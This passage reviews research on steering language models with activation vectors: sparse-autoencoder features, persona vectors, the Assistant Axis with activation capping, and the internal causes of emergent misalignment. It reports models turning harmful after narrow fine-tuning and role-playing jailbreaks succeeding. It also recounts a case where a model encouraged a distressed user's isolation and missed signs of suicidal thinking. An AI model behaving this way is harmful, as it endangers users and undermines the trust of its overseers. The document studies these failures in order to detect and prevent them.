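Most of the improvements since AxBench require labels, which SAEs were meant to do without. The output score is the exception because it needs only a neutral prompt, but someone still has to match the feature to a concept, and AxBench tuned the coefficient using a judge that was given the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's method needs tagged posts, and they describe it as supervised. The hybrids need contrast data, as a difference in means does, plus a trained SAE. *Information-Theoretic Design* used between 10,000 and 16,000 example texts for each of the seven question types, compared with 144 per concept in AxBench.

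Someone who has labelled examples could use them to train a vector directly, as ReFT-r1 does. None of the three hybrid studies includes ReFT-r1 in its main comparisons, so it is unclear whether an SAE is the best way to improve on a contrast vector. Trying a hybrid takes little extra compute if a suitable SAE is available, but the case for training a new SAE just for this purpose is much weaker.

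The methods of Arad and colleagues and of Jørgensen and Hansen keep more of the original advantage because they start from the dictionary and look for features that work. They are of limited use to someone who needs one particular concept, but they can cover many concepts at once. Jørgensen and Hansen could process most of the forums within 24 hours on a single server. Steering is also a way to check the labels they found. If amplifying a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is less likely to be an accident of the posts that produced it.

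## Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis, 2025 and 2026

While some researchers looked for better SAE features, others made contrast vectors easier to produce. CAA needs hundreds of multiple-choice questions about each behaviour. In July 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a method that needs only the name of a character trait and a short description, because language models generate the other inputs. The resulting persona vector is a difference in means for a trait such as sycophancy, evil or a tendency to hallucinate (state invented facts).

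### From a description to a vector

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, fill in some details. It has five steps:

1. Give a language model the description of the trait. It writes pairs of opposed system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it, and questions whose answers can show the trait.
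2. Have the target model answer the questions under both kinds of prompt. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five versions of the prompt.
3. Have a judge model score every answer from 0 to 100, once for the intended behaviour and once for coherence, and discard those that score too low on either.
4. Average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers in each group, and subtract one group's average from the other's.
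5. Do this at several layers and keep the vector that steers best.

Using whole answers avoids CAA's problem with answer letters. But the model writes one group of answers under an instruction to show the trait and the other under an instruction to avoid it, so the vector may also include other effects of the instructions, such as a general readiness to play a role.

Steering with the vector works as it does in CAA. Lambert reports that a vector for evil produced slightly less ethical advice at a coefficient of 0.5, suggestions of manipulation and deception at 1.5, and enthusiastic, extreme content at 2.5.

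The same vector can also be used to predict, before the model answers, how strongly the answer will show the trait. The prediction uses the vector's dot product with the activation at the last token of the prompt. It may be of limited use, because some prompts openly ask for the trait and are easy to tell from the rest. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that most of the correlation in the original paper came from distinguishing between types of prompt, and that the correlation was weaker within a single type.

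A related measure screens training data by comparing the activations for a training answer with the model's usual activations along the trait vector. A large difference suggests that training on the answer would push the model towards the trait. Lambert reports that this measure catches examples that ordinary content filters miss.

### Adding a trait to keep it out

Fine-tuning can accidentally change a model's character, for instance when many training answers flatter the user. Subtracting the trait vector during inference can reduce the effect, but the weights stay changed. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

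A small example shows the reasoning behind adding the vector during training. Suppose each activation has three numbers, and the first tracks sycophancy. The model normally produces a 1 there, but the training answers fit best when the number is 4. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model produces a 4 by itself. If the researchers add (3,0,0) during training, the number is already 4, so training doesn't need to change the weights to raise it. When they remove the vector afterward, the number returns to 1, and the model can still keep whatever else it learned.

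Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues tried a more obvious approach, penalising movement along the trait vector during training, but that it failed because the model learned to express the same trait along other directions. Preventative steering partly avoids this problem by removing the pressure to learn the trait.

If this reasoning is right, subtracting the vector during training should strengthen the unwanted trait. In the example, subtracting 3 gives −2, so the weights have to add 6 to reach 4. When the subtraction stops, the model produces 7. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a similar result in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. After they fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about 24 percent of the time. Steering away from the misaligned direction during training raised the figure to about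 50 percent, while steering with random vectors left it the same or lower.

Two months after publishing the method, Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved the model's general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also preserved safety. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the traits from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent. Then they repeated the training while adding the trait vector at various strengths.

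The table shows the results at the highest strength, 3. The last two columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Trait | Model | Trait still expressed | Attacks, strength 0 | Attacks, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
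| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

Preventative steering only partly prevented the traits, and its effect on hallucination was small. It did much more to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers had badly weakened these refusals, and adding the hallucination vector prevented most of the damage. One possible reason is that the opposite of a hallucinated answer is often an admission that the model can't answer, which resembles a refusal. The vector might then contain a general willingness to answer, and adding it would keep fine-tuning from building that willingness into the weights. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

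The side effects could have been harmful instead. For sycophancy, the safety tests gave conflicting results. On the largest model, the HarmBench result did not change, but compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest rose from 42 to 59 percent. Scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed these side effects.

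In the same study, Tang and colleagues tested subtracting the vectors during use on the original models, which had never been through the harmful fine-tuning and showed the traits much less to begin with. Subtraction held both traits below 6 percent, with coherence above 89 percent in every case except hallucination on Llama, where it fell to 40 percent. These results make subtraction look far more effective, but because the models differed, the comparison doesn't show which method works better on a model that would otherwise pick up the trait.

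Steering during training can also teach a behaviour that developers want. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, used it in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to a question and training favours those with the highest rewards. If none of the answers shows the behaviour, there is nothing to reward, so they steered the answers at different strengths. Each answer's reward was

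(score for correctness) + α·(steering coefficient)

where α sets how much the behaviour matters. The final model needs no steering. They report better control than with ordinary rewards for the behaviour, without a loss of accuracy, on tasks that included adjusting the length and technical level of explanations. One weakness is that the second term rewards the coefficient rather than the behaviour itself. Tan and colleagues had found many inputs on which CAA vectors had the opposite of the intended effect, and on such inputs this formula would reward the wrong answer.

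### When traits appear, and which ones move

Persona vectors can be extracted early in a model's training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits through 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released copies from throughout pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Models at this stage can't follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue the story.

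Extraction produced working vectors after only 0.22 percent of pretraining. The traits may have been present sooner, since the method works only once the model can write coherent sentences. Steering toward evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely appeared by the end of pretraining.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, which is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions but still a wide angle. The early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. This is good evidence that later training works with traits the model has already learned. It also shows that a vector can steer a model without closely matching the model's final direction for a trait.

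Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested many more traits (53) on two open models. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. It was intractable if it started low and gained little, or if they could not extract a usable vector.

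| Type of trait | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour as a clinician | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General personality and style | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Teaching young children | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Working as an agent | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The two models differed most on personality and style. The counts for gpt-oss-20b exclude evil because the model refused to write any of the evil answers needed to build a vector. Zeng and colleagues recovered the trait with a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model, so the refusal did not mean the model lacked a representation of evil.

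A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which traits in the clinical group were desirable. The six traits that both models showed by default were all judged desirable, and no undesirable trait was a default.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that defaults such as resourcefulness are part of how the model normally works rather than separate directions that can be activated. Their experiment can't establish this because they only added vectors, and a trait that already scores 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points. Subtracting the vectors might have shown that the defaults also depend on particular directions.

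They also steered Qwen3-8B with two personality vectors at once, covering all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. Some pairs of steerable traits weakened each other badly, but pairs that included a default trait never did. They applied both vectors at full strength, so the combined change may have been too large for the model. Lambert describes more encouraging results from Feng and colleagues, who built vectors for both ends of each of the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions. For nine of the ten vectors, the personality score changed almost in proportion to the coefficient, and combining vectors shifted more than one dimension at once.

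### The Assistant among 275 characters

If pretraining teaches a model many characters, the helpful assistant is presumably one of them. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, from Anthropic's fellowship programme and elsewhere, tried to locate it among the others. They had three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and trickster. They then averaged the activations for each role and used PCA to find the main ways the roles differed.

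In all three models, the largest difference was between fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, and professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The model's default character lay close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as a difference in means:

v = (mean activation for default answers) − (mean activation for role-playing answers)

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. Qwen 3 32B, for example, stopped presenting itself as a language model and invented a birthplace and years of work experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that ask them to play a harmful character.

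The axis already exists in pretrained models, before chat training. When Lu and colleagues added it to these models, the models wrote more often as therapists or consultants and less often as people with a religious purpose. Chat training therefore seems to have built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters.

Lu and colleagues also measured movement along the axis during long conversations, with other language models playing the users. The models stayed near the Assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it when a user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The researchers call this movement persona drift. The latest user message alone predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in the change from the previous answer. A model may therefore end up far from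 the Assistant end mainly because the conversation has become more emotional, and less because of earlier drift.

Distance from the Assistant was moderately correlated with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The axis measures how far the model is from its usual character, and a different character isn't necessarily a bad one. For example, the angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

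### Activation capping

Adding the Assistant Axis at every token would also change answers that were already fine. Activation capping changes only activations that have moved too far from the Assistant. For an axis v of length 1 and a threshold t, the rule is

h′ = h + max(0, t − h·v)·v

Suppose v is (1,0,0) and t is 3. The activation (1,2,0) becomes (3,2,0), and (5,2,0) stays the same. Despite its name, the method sets a minimum on the activation's component along v. It resembles the version of SAE clamping that only raises a feature's activation, but its direction is a difference in means.

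Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the values recorded across default and role-playing answers, which was close to the average for the ordinary Assistant. Capping one layer had little effect, so they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

With the best settings, harmful answers to the role-playing jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 percent. Scores did not fall overall on four benchmarks for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some improved slightly. This is a much better trade-off than O'Brien and colleagues got by clamping an SAE feature for refusal, though the models and tests differed.

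These results are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same tests. Capping also left many jailbreaks working. They succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time without steering, so a 60 percent reduction would leave at least a quarter working. The main results compare capping only with an unsteered model, so it is unclear how much of the benefit a good system prompt could provide.

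Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations that had gone wrong, this time with capping. In one of the originals, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a distressed user's wish to withdraw from everyone else and missed signs of suicidal thinking. With capping, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The replay used the original user messages, so it shows how capping changed the model's replies but not how a real person would have responded to the new ones.

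### Thresholds that work only in English

Lu and colleagues worked in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, built a separate Assistant Axis in Qwen3-32B for each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, while two separate versions of the English axis had a similarity of 0.969. Two versions of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886, so sampling noise was greater in Swahili, but it was too small to explain the difference between the Swahili and English axes.

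The threshold is a bigger practical problem than the direction. The average default activation was above the English threshold in English but below it in each of the other 30 languages. A cap calibrated in English would therefore alter ordinary answers in those 30 languages, most of all in the ones with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues inferred this from the activations and did not run the cap in those languages.

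The English direction itself worked quite well in other languages. In nine languages, steering towards the Assistant along each language's own axis reduced the share of harmful answers to a role-playing jailbreak from 51 to 23 percent, and strong steering along the English axis was about as effective. The clearest difference came from steering away from the Assistant, where a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers than the English axis. A developer might therefore be able to use one direction for all languages and recalibrate only the threshold.

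### Two routes to emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can change a model's character much more than conversation does. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. The model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

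Two groups then looked for the cause inside the models, one with an SAE and one with differences in means. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They ran the model on 44 questions before and after harmful fine-tuning and listed the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered with each of these features and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

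The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues called the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. Adding its decoder vector made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several other features were about sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

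Soligo and colleagues found a direction for misalignment without using an SAE. They took a misaligned model and computed the difference between its average activations on misaligned answers and on aligned ones. Nadaf reports from their paper that removing this direction at every layer reduced misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 percent, and removing it at one layer reduced them to 4 percent. Wang and colleagues note in their summary of the work that adding the direction to an aligned model caused misalignment.

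Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice had nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8 at almost every layer. Removing one model's direction from two others eliminated 78 percent of the misalignment in one and 90 percent in the other. Wang and colleagues also found that subtracting the same SAE features reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data. But their features all came from one SAE, so they did not test whether directions computed separately from each model would be similar. In both studies, the models that shared a direction were fine-tuned from the same original model, so neither result shows that unrelated models share one.

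Wang and colleagues' SAE revealed more about what had changed, linking the misalignment to recognisable kinds of text and separating it into parts with different effects. The toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce errors. Soligo and colleagues could also build separate vectors for particular kinds of misbehaviour, but only after choosing which kinds to look for.

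The SAE also detected the change earlier. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. In the mixtures tested, misaligned answers first appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. A contrastive vector can't be computed from a model's own misaligned and aligned answers until it gives some misaligned ones, although a vector from another model could serve as the detector.

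Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler representation engineering would have, but they give no numerical comparison. They also acknowledge that the problem was fairly easy, since they already knew which behaviour to look for and had questions that produced it. When they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 out of 2.1 million, although someone would have had to recognise them as the important ones.

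In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar SAE features in four open models. Steering with a single feature caused previously well-behaved models to give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that a model learns such characters in pretraining, and that narrow harmful training makes one of them more active because a more active character makes the bad answers in the training data more likely.

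Nadaf tested this explanation with contrast data from a model that had never undergone the harmful training. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful, so the wording of the answers could not contribute to the difference. Nadaf kept four directions for each of four subjects and found that the subjects largely shared them. Removing the shared directions throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers.

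This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. Nadaf did not check whether the model could still portray a reckless character or how its general abilities had changed. The removal might therefore have worked by preventing the model from representing such characters at all.

The persona explanation also may not cover every kind of fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. When they trained only small added matrices, 3.4 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and its activations moved towards the misaligned persona. When they updated all the weights, 0.3 percent of answers were misaligned, and the activations moved slightly away from that persona.

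Rates this low are hard to interpret. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Retraining also may not fully repair a model. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with 35 steps of training on good examples. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so training on an unrelated subject may have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without undoing what the model had learned.

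## Why a difference of averages often steers as well as a learned feature

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why the difference in means steered better than SAE features on AxBench, and more than one could be true. Some explain why a difference in means can beat an SAE feature, while others only explain why it can beat a linear probe trained on the same examples.

### Labelled examples aim at the wanted concept

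The simplest explanation is that the difference of averages is supervised. The difference between the averages for polite and impolite replies is almost certain to include politeness, because the replies were chosen to differ in it. An SAE has to learn politeness as a single feature without that supervision, and the feature's label has to be accurate enough for someone to find it.

Whether an SAE has a feature for a particular concept depends partly on luck. Jørgensen and Hansen cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Jørgensen and Hansen also suspect that popular topics are more likely to get a feature, because an SAE lowers its reconstruction loss most by representing what occurs often. Their tests left out rarely used tags, so the tests may have favoured topics that the SAE was likely to have learned.

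Jørgensen and Hansen's results are still the best evidence for the supervision explanation, because public SAEs steered much better once labelled forum posts determined which features to use and what to call them. Better names probably explain only part of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen went back to the original automatic labels, the features their method had chosen still steered better than randomly chosen ones. This suggests that the labelled posts also helped select better features, although features that match a clear topic may simply have more accurate automatic labels.

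Steering performance must depend on how a method uses labels as well as on whether it has them. On AxBench, linear probes learned from the same labelled examples as the difference in means, yet they steered worse than SAE features, and using the examples to choose the SAE features did not help.

### How SAEs divide up concepts

An SAE may divide a concept it has learned between several features, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using the first letter of a word, because the right answer is always known. In one Gemma Scope SAE, they found one feature for words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". Similarly, a large SAE may have separate features for algebra and geometry where a smaller one has a single feature for mathematics.

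A user who steers with the algebra feature will probably get algebra rather than mathematics in general. A difference in means combines the narrower features. If half of the mathematical examples are about algebra and half are about geometry, their average contains some of both.

Chanin and colleagues also found a less obvious problem, which they call feature absorption. One feature was active on most words beginning with "s", but not on "short". Instead, a feature for the word "short" was active, and its decoder vector included a small component in the direction for beginning with "s". That component was only about a fifth as large as in the main feature's vector, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off the "short" feature made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "s" component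 from the feature's vector, switching it off had little effect.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the direction (1,0) represents beginning with "s", and (0,1) represents everything else about the word "short", so the activation for "short" is (1,1). An SAE can reconstruct it using two features of strength 1, whose vectors have length 1, with a penalty of 2λ. It can also use one feature with the vector (1,1), which has length 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the single feature, which has the lower penalty. If the penalty counts active features instead, the reduction is larger, from two to one.

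Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in cases like this, where one concept occurs only together with a broader one. They also trained a small SAE on artificial data with four known concepts. It recovered all four when the concepts occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. They then tested hundreds of SAEs on a language model and found absorption in every one, more often in the larger and sparser ones.

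These experiments are strong evidence that SAEs divide concepts in inconvenient ways, but only indirect evidence about steering, because they were about spelling and detection. In the artificial data, the decoder vector for the broad concept was still correct, so steering with it should have worked. The narrow feature's vector changed because it now included the broad concept too. Absorption should therefore mainly harm detection, while splitting is the more likely reason for a single feature to steer badly.

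Liu and colleagues looked for signs of splitting by comparing the decoder vectors of their ranked features with the direction of a linear probe trained for the same task. The similarity fell quickly down the ranking, but a few low-ranked features still had vectors very close to the probe direction, as one would expect if a concept had split into several features and only some of them had ranked highly. Recovering such features improved success by at most a few points, so splitting probably does little harm when steering already uses a hundred features. It may do much more harm when steering uses only one, as in AxBench.

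### Detecting a concept and causing it

Linear probes used the same labels as the difference in means, so their poor results need a different explanation. One possibility is that the best direction for detecting a concept is often a bad direction for producing it.

For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, and the positive examples average 1 higher than the negative examples on the first number and the same on the second. The difference in means is then d = (1,0). Within each group, both numbers have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix S has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1).

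A linear classifier with weights w gives each activation the score w·x. To separate the groups well, it needs a large gap between their average scores compared with the spread of scores within each group. The best weights are those that maximise

(w·d)² / (wᵀSw)

where the top is the squared gap and the bottom is the variance of the scores within a group. At the maximum, Sw is proportional to d, so w points along S⁻¹d, where S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. In the example,

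S⁻¹d = (2.78, −2.22)

which is the direction (1, −0.8). The second number says nothing about the concept by itself, but it shares most of its random variation with the first. Subtracting 0.8 of it cancels much of that variation and reduces the variance of the scores from 1 to 0.36.

This makes a better detector, but it is a strange way to change an activation. To raise the first number by 1, someone can add (1,0), the difference in means, or (1, −0.8), the classifier's direction. Adding the classifier's direction also lowers the second number by 0.8, although the two numbers normally rise together. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual such a change is, given the normal variation within a group:

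D² = vᵀS⁻¹v

Here v is the added vector. The result is 2.78 for the difference in means and 8.11 for the classifier's direction. If the activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, adding v to the average negative example gives a point with about 25 percent of the peak density for the difference in means and under 2 percent for the classifier's direction. Only the difference in means leads exactly to the average positive example.

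The size of this gap depends on treating the first number as the concept. If the concept is instead the classifier's own score, adding the classifier's direction, (1, −0.8), raises it by 1.64, while adding the difference in means, (1, 0), raises it by 1. Shortening the classifier's step until both raise the score equally reduces its penalty to 3.02. The difference in means still does slightly better, at 2.78, and in this model no other direction can produce the same change in score with a lower penalty.

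Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they interpret brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. The first records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it gives both sensors equally large weights, even though the second contains none of the brain signal. A surgeon who used these weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

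Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish between a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, and a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. For a single signal, they convert a filter w into a pattern a with the formula

a ∝ Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the data and ∝ means "is proportional to". Applied to the classifier above, this gives the direction (1,0), which is the difference in means. Steering is an attempt to make a signal appear, so it makes sense to use the pattern.

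In an SAE, the encoder vector is the filter and the decoder vector is the pattern, so steering with SAE features already uses the pattern. The distinction between filters and patterns can therefore help explain why a difference in means steers better than a probe, but not why it would steer better than an SAE's decoder vector.

The two-number example shows why probes might steer badly, but it does not prove that this happens in language models. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and later layers may respond to them in complicated ways. The experimental evidence is also mixed. The difference in means clearly beat probe directions on AxBench and in Li and colleagues' work on truthfulness. But Liu and colleagues found that a probe direction had a higher success rate than CAA on all three tasks on Llama-2-7B, by about 2 to 3 percentage points. On Gemma-2-2B, the probe was 2 points better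 at changing sentiment, 7 points worse at reducing toxicity, and 18 points worse at handling conflicts between sources of knowledge, where it hardly improved on the unsteered model.

The results may be mixed partly because probes differ in how far they move from the difference in means during training. If a probe starts with its weights at zero and trains on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the first step of ordinary training points exactly along the difference in means. Longer training brings the probe closer to the best classifier. A probe trained briefly or with a strong penalty on large weights may therefore steer almost like a difference in means, while a more accurate probe may not.

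### A guarantee when the model's own concept is unknown

The covariance example says nothing about how the model itself uses the concept. In 2023, Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI published an argument for the difference in means that allows for this uncertainty. The person steering has examples of a concept such as truth, but the labels may contain mistakes, and the model may use a slightly different concept. Belrose assumes that the model computes its concept with an unknown linear formula,

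score = β·x + α

and that this score predicts the human labels at least slightly better than a constant guess would.

Belrose proves from this weak assumption that β must have a positive dot product with the difference in means. If it did not, the positive examples would have an average score no higher than the negative ones, and a constant guess would do at least as well. Adding the difference in means therefore always raises the model's score. No other direction has this guarantee, because the assumption does not limit the part of β perpendicular to the difference in means.

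In the two-number example, the model's formula might have β = (1, 5). Adding the difference in means, (1, 0), raises the model's score by 1. Adding the classifier's direction, (1, −0.8), changes the score by 1 − 4 = −3, which steers the model the wrong way. If β were (1, −0.8), the classifier's direction would do better, raising the score by 1.64 instead of 1, but the difference in means is the safe choice when β is unknown.

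This is a theorem, and unlike the covariance argument it applies to SAE features as well as probes. But it guarantees only that the score will rise, possibly by an arbitrarily small amount. It also assumes exact averages, whereas real ones come from a limited number of examples. A direction that is safest in the worst case may not be the best on average. An SAE feature that matches the direction the model uses will do better than the difference in means for the same size of change.

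The assumption of a linear formula is also doubtful for some behaviours. If the formula were linear, adding a fixed vector would change the score by the same amount for every input. But Tan and colleagues found that CAA can work on some inputs and backfire on others, so for some behaviours the model's output must depend nonlinearly on the activation, a case the theorem does not cover.

### How SAEs misread steering vectors

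If a contrast vector is a mixture of many features, an SAE might be expected to identify them. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that the obvious method gives misleading answers. They used CAA to build a corrigibility vector for Gemma 2 2B from 340 contrast pairs, then put the vector through a Gemma Scope SAE as if it were an ordinary activation. For comparison, they did the same with a vector of zeros. Four of the five most active features were the same:

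| SAE feature | Activation for the corrigibility vector | Activation for a vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The SAE's output mostly reflected its own offsets, the fixed numbers that its encoder adds. All of a model's activations share a component, whatever the text, and the encoder learns offsets that cancel its effect. Suppose ordinary activations have an average dot product of −80 with a feature's encoder vector. The encoder learns an offset of about 80, which keeps the feature close to zero most of the time. Subtracting one activation from another removes the −80, but the encoder still adds 80, so the feature appears to be strongly active. Scaling up the steering vector does not help, because it does not restore the −80.

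Mayne and colleagues also point out that a contrast vector can lower some features while it raises others, but an SAE never gives a feature an activation below zero. Feature 14004, for example, was strongly active on the prompts that showed a lack of corrigibility and not on the others, so the steering vector pushes against it. The SAE gave this feature an activation of zero and instead activated feature 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt. The two features point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.82), so a push against one resembles a push towards the other.

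These results explain why earlier attempts to rebuild steering vectors from SAE features sometimes failed, but they don't show that the features steer badly. Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE separately on the positive and negative activations and then subtracting the results, which avoids both problems. The later methods that combine contrast data with SAEs do much the same.

The negative coefficients could still matter for steering. A contrast vector for corrigibility can strengthen features that favour it and weaken those that oppose it in a single step, while adding one SAE feature cannot do both. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2 percent of the features active on positive or negative prompts were more active on the negative ones. Features unrelated to corrigibility would also split about evenly, so this figure is less informative than it looks. Removing the negative part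 of the vector and measuring how much of the steering effect remains would be more useful.

### Moving many features together

More generally, a behaviour such as refusal may involve many features, which a contrast vector would move all at once. Templeton and colleagues suspected something similar when they had to clamp single features so strongly.

Suppose four features contribute equally to a behaviour, with decoder vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. Steering along one of them with a vector of length 1 adds 1 to their total. A contrast vector of the same length that contains all four equally adds 0.5 to each, or 2 in total, so it has twice the effect and changes no feature by more than 0.5.

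The disadvantage of a difference of averages is entanglement: the vector also changes unrelated features that happen to differ between the positive and negative examples. If two unrelated features differ by as much as the four relevant ones, a vector of length 1 adds 0.41 to each of the six. The total for the behaviour is then 1.63, which is still better than using one feature, but the unrelated features also change by 0.82 in total. An SAE feature avoids this problem if it is as specific as its label, but O'Brien and colleagues' results with refusal show that it may not be.

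Liu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with between 100 and 1,500 of the highest-ranked features. Steering success usually rose quickly as they added features, then levelled off or fell. This fits the idea that several features contribute to these behaviours, but it also suggests that much of a contrast vector is unnecessary or harmful.

Some behaviours don't seem to need many features. Vetter and colleagues made well-behaved models give misaligned answers by steering with one SAE feature. Moving many features together may therefore be an advantage mainly when no single feature has a broad effect on the behaviour.

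### Different vectors, similar effects

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) examined how adding a steering vector affects a model's later layers. They studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, steering the models to answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. They compared a difference in means, computed from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, with two vectors trained by gradient descent. One was trained to make the wanted text more likely, and the other to favour the wanted reply over its opposite.

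For each vector, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between the model's parts that preserved at least 85 percent of the vector's effect. In Gemma and Llama, about 10 percent of the connections in the later layers were enough, while a random set twice as large preserved less than 10 percent of the effect. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by roughly 90 percent or more, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others.

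This helps explain why a crude average can be good enough. A vector can work without closely matching an ideal direction if it contains enough of whatever the circuit responds to. A larger coefficient can make up for a weak match, although it also increases the unrelated part of the vector. The evidence is limited to refusal, and all three vectors came from labelled data and were applied at the same layer. Cheng and colleagues did not test an SAE feature, so it is unknown whether one would use the same circuit.

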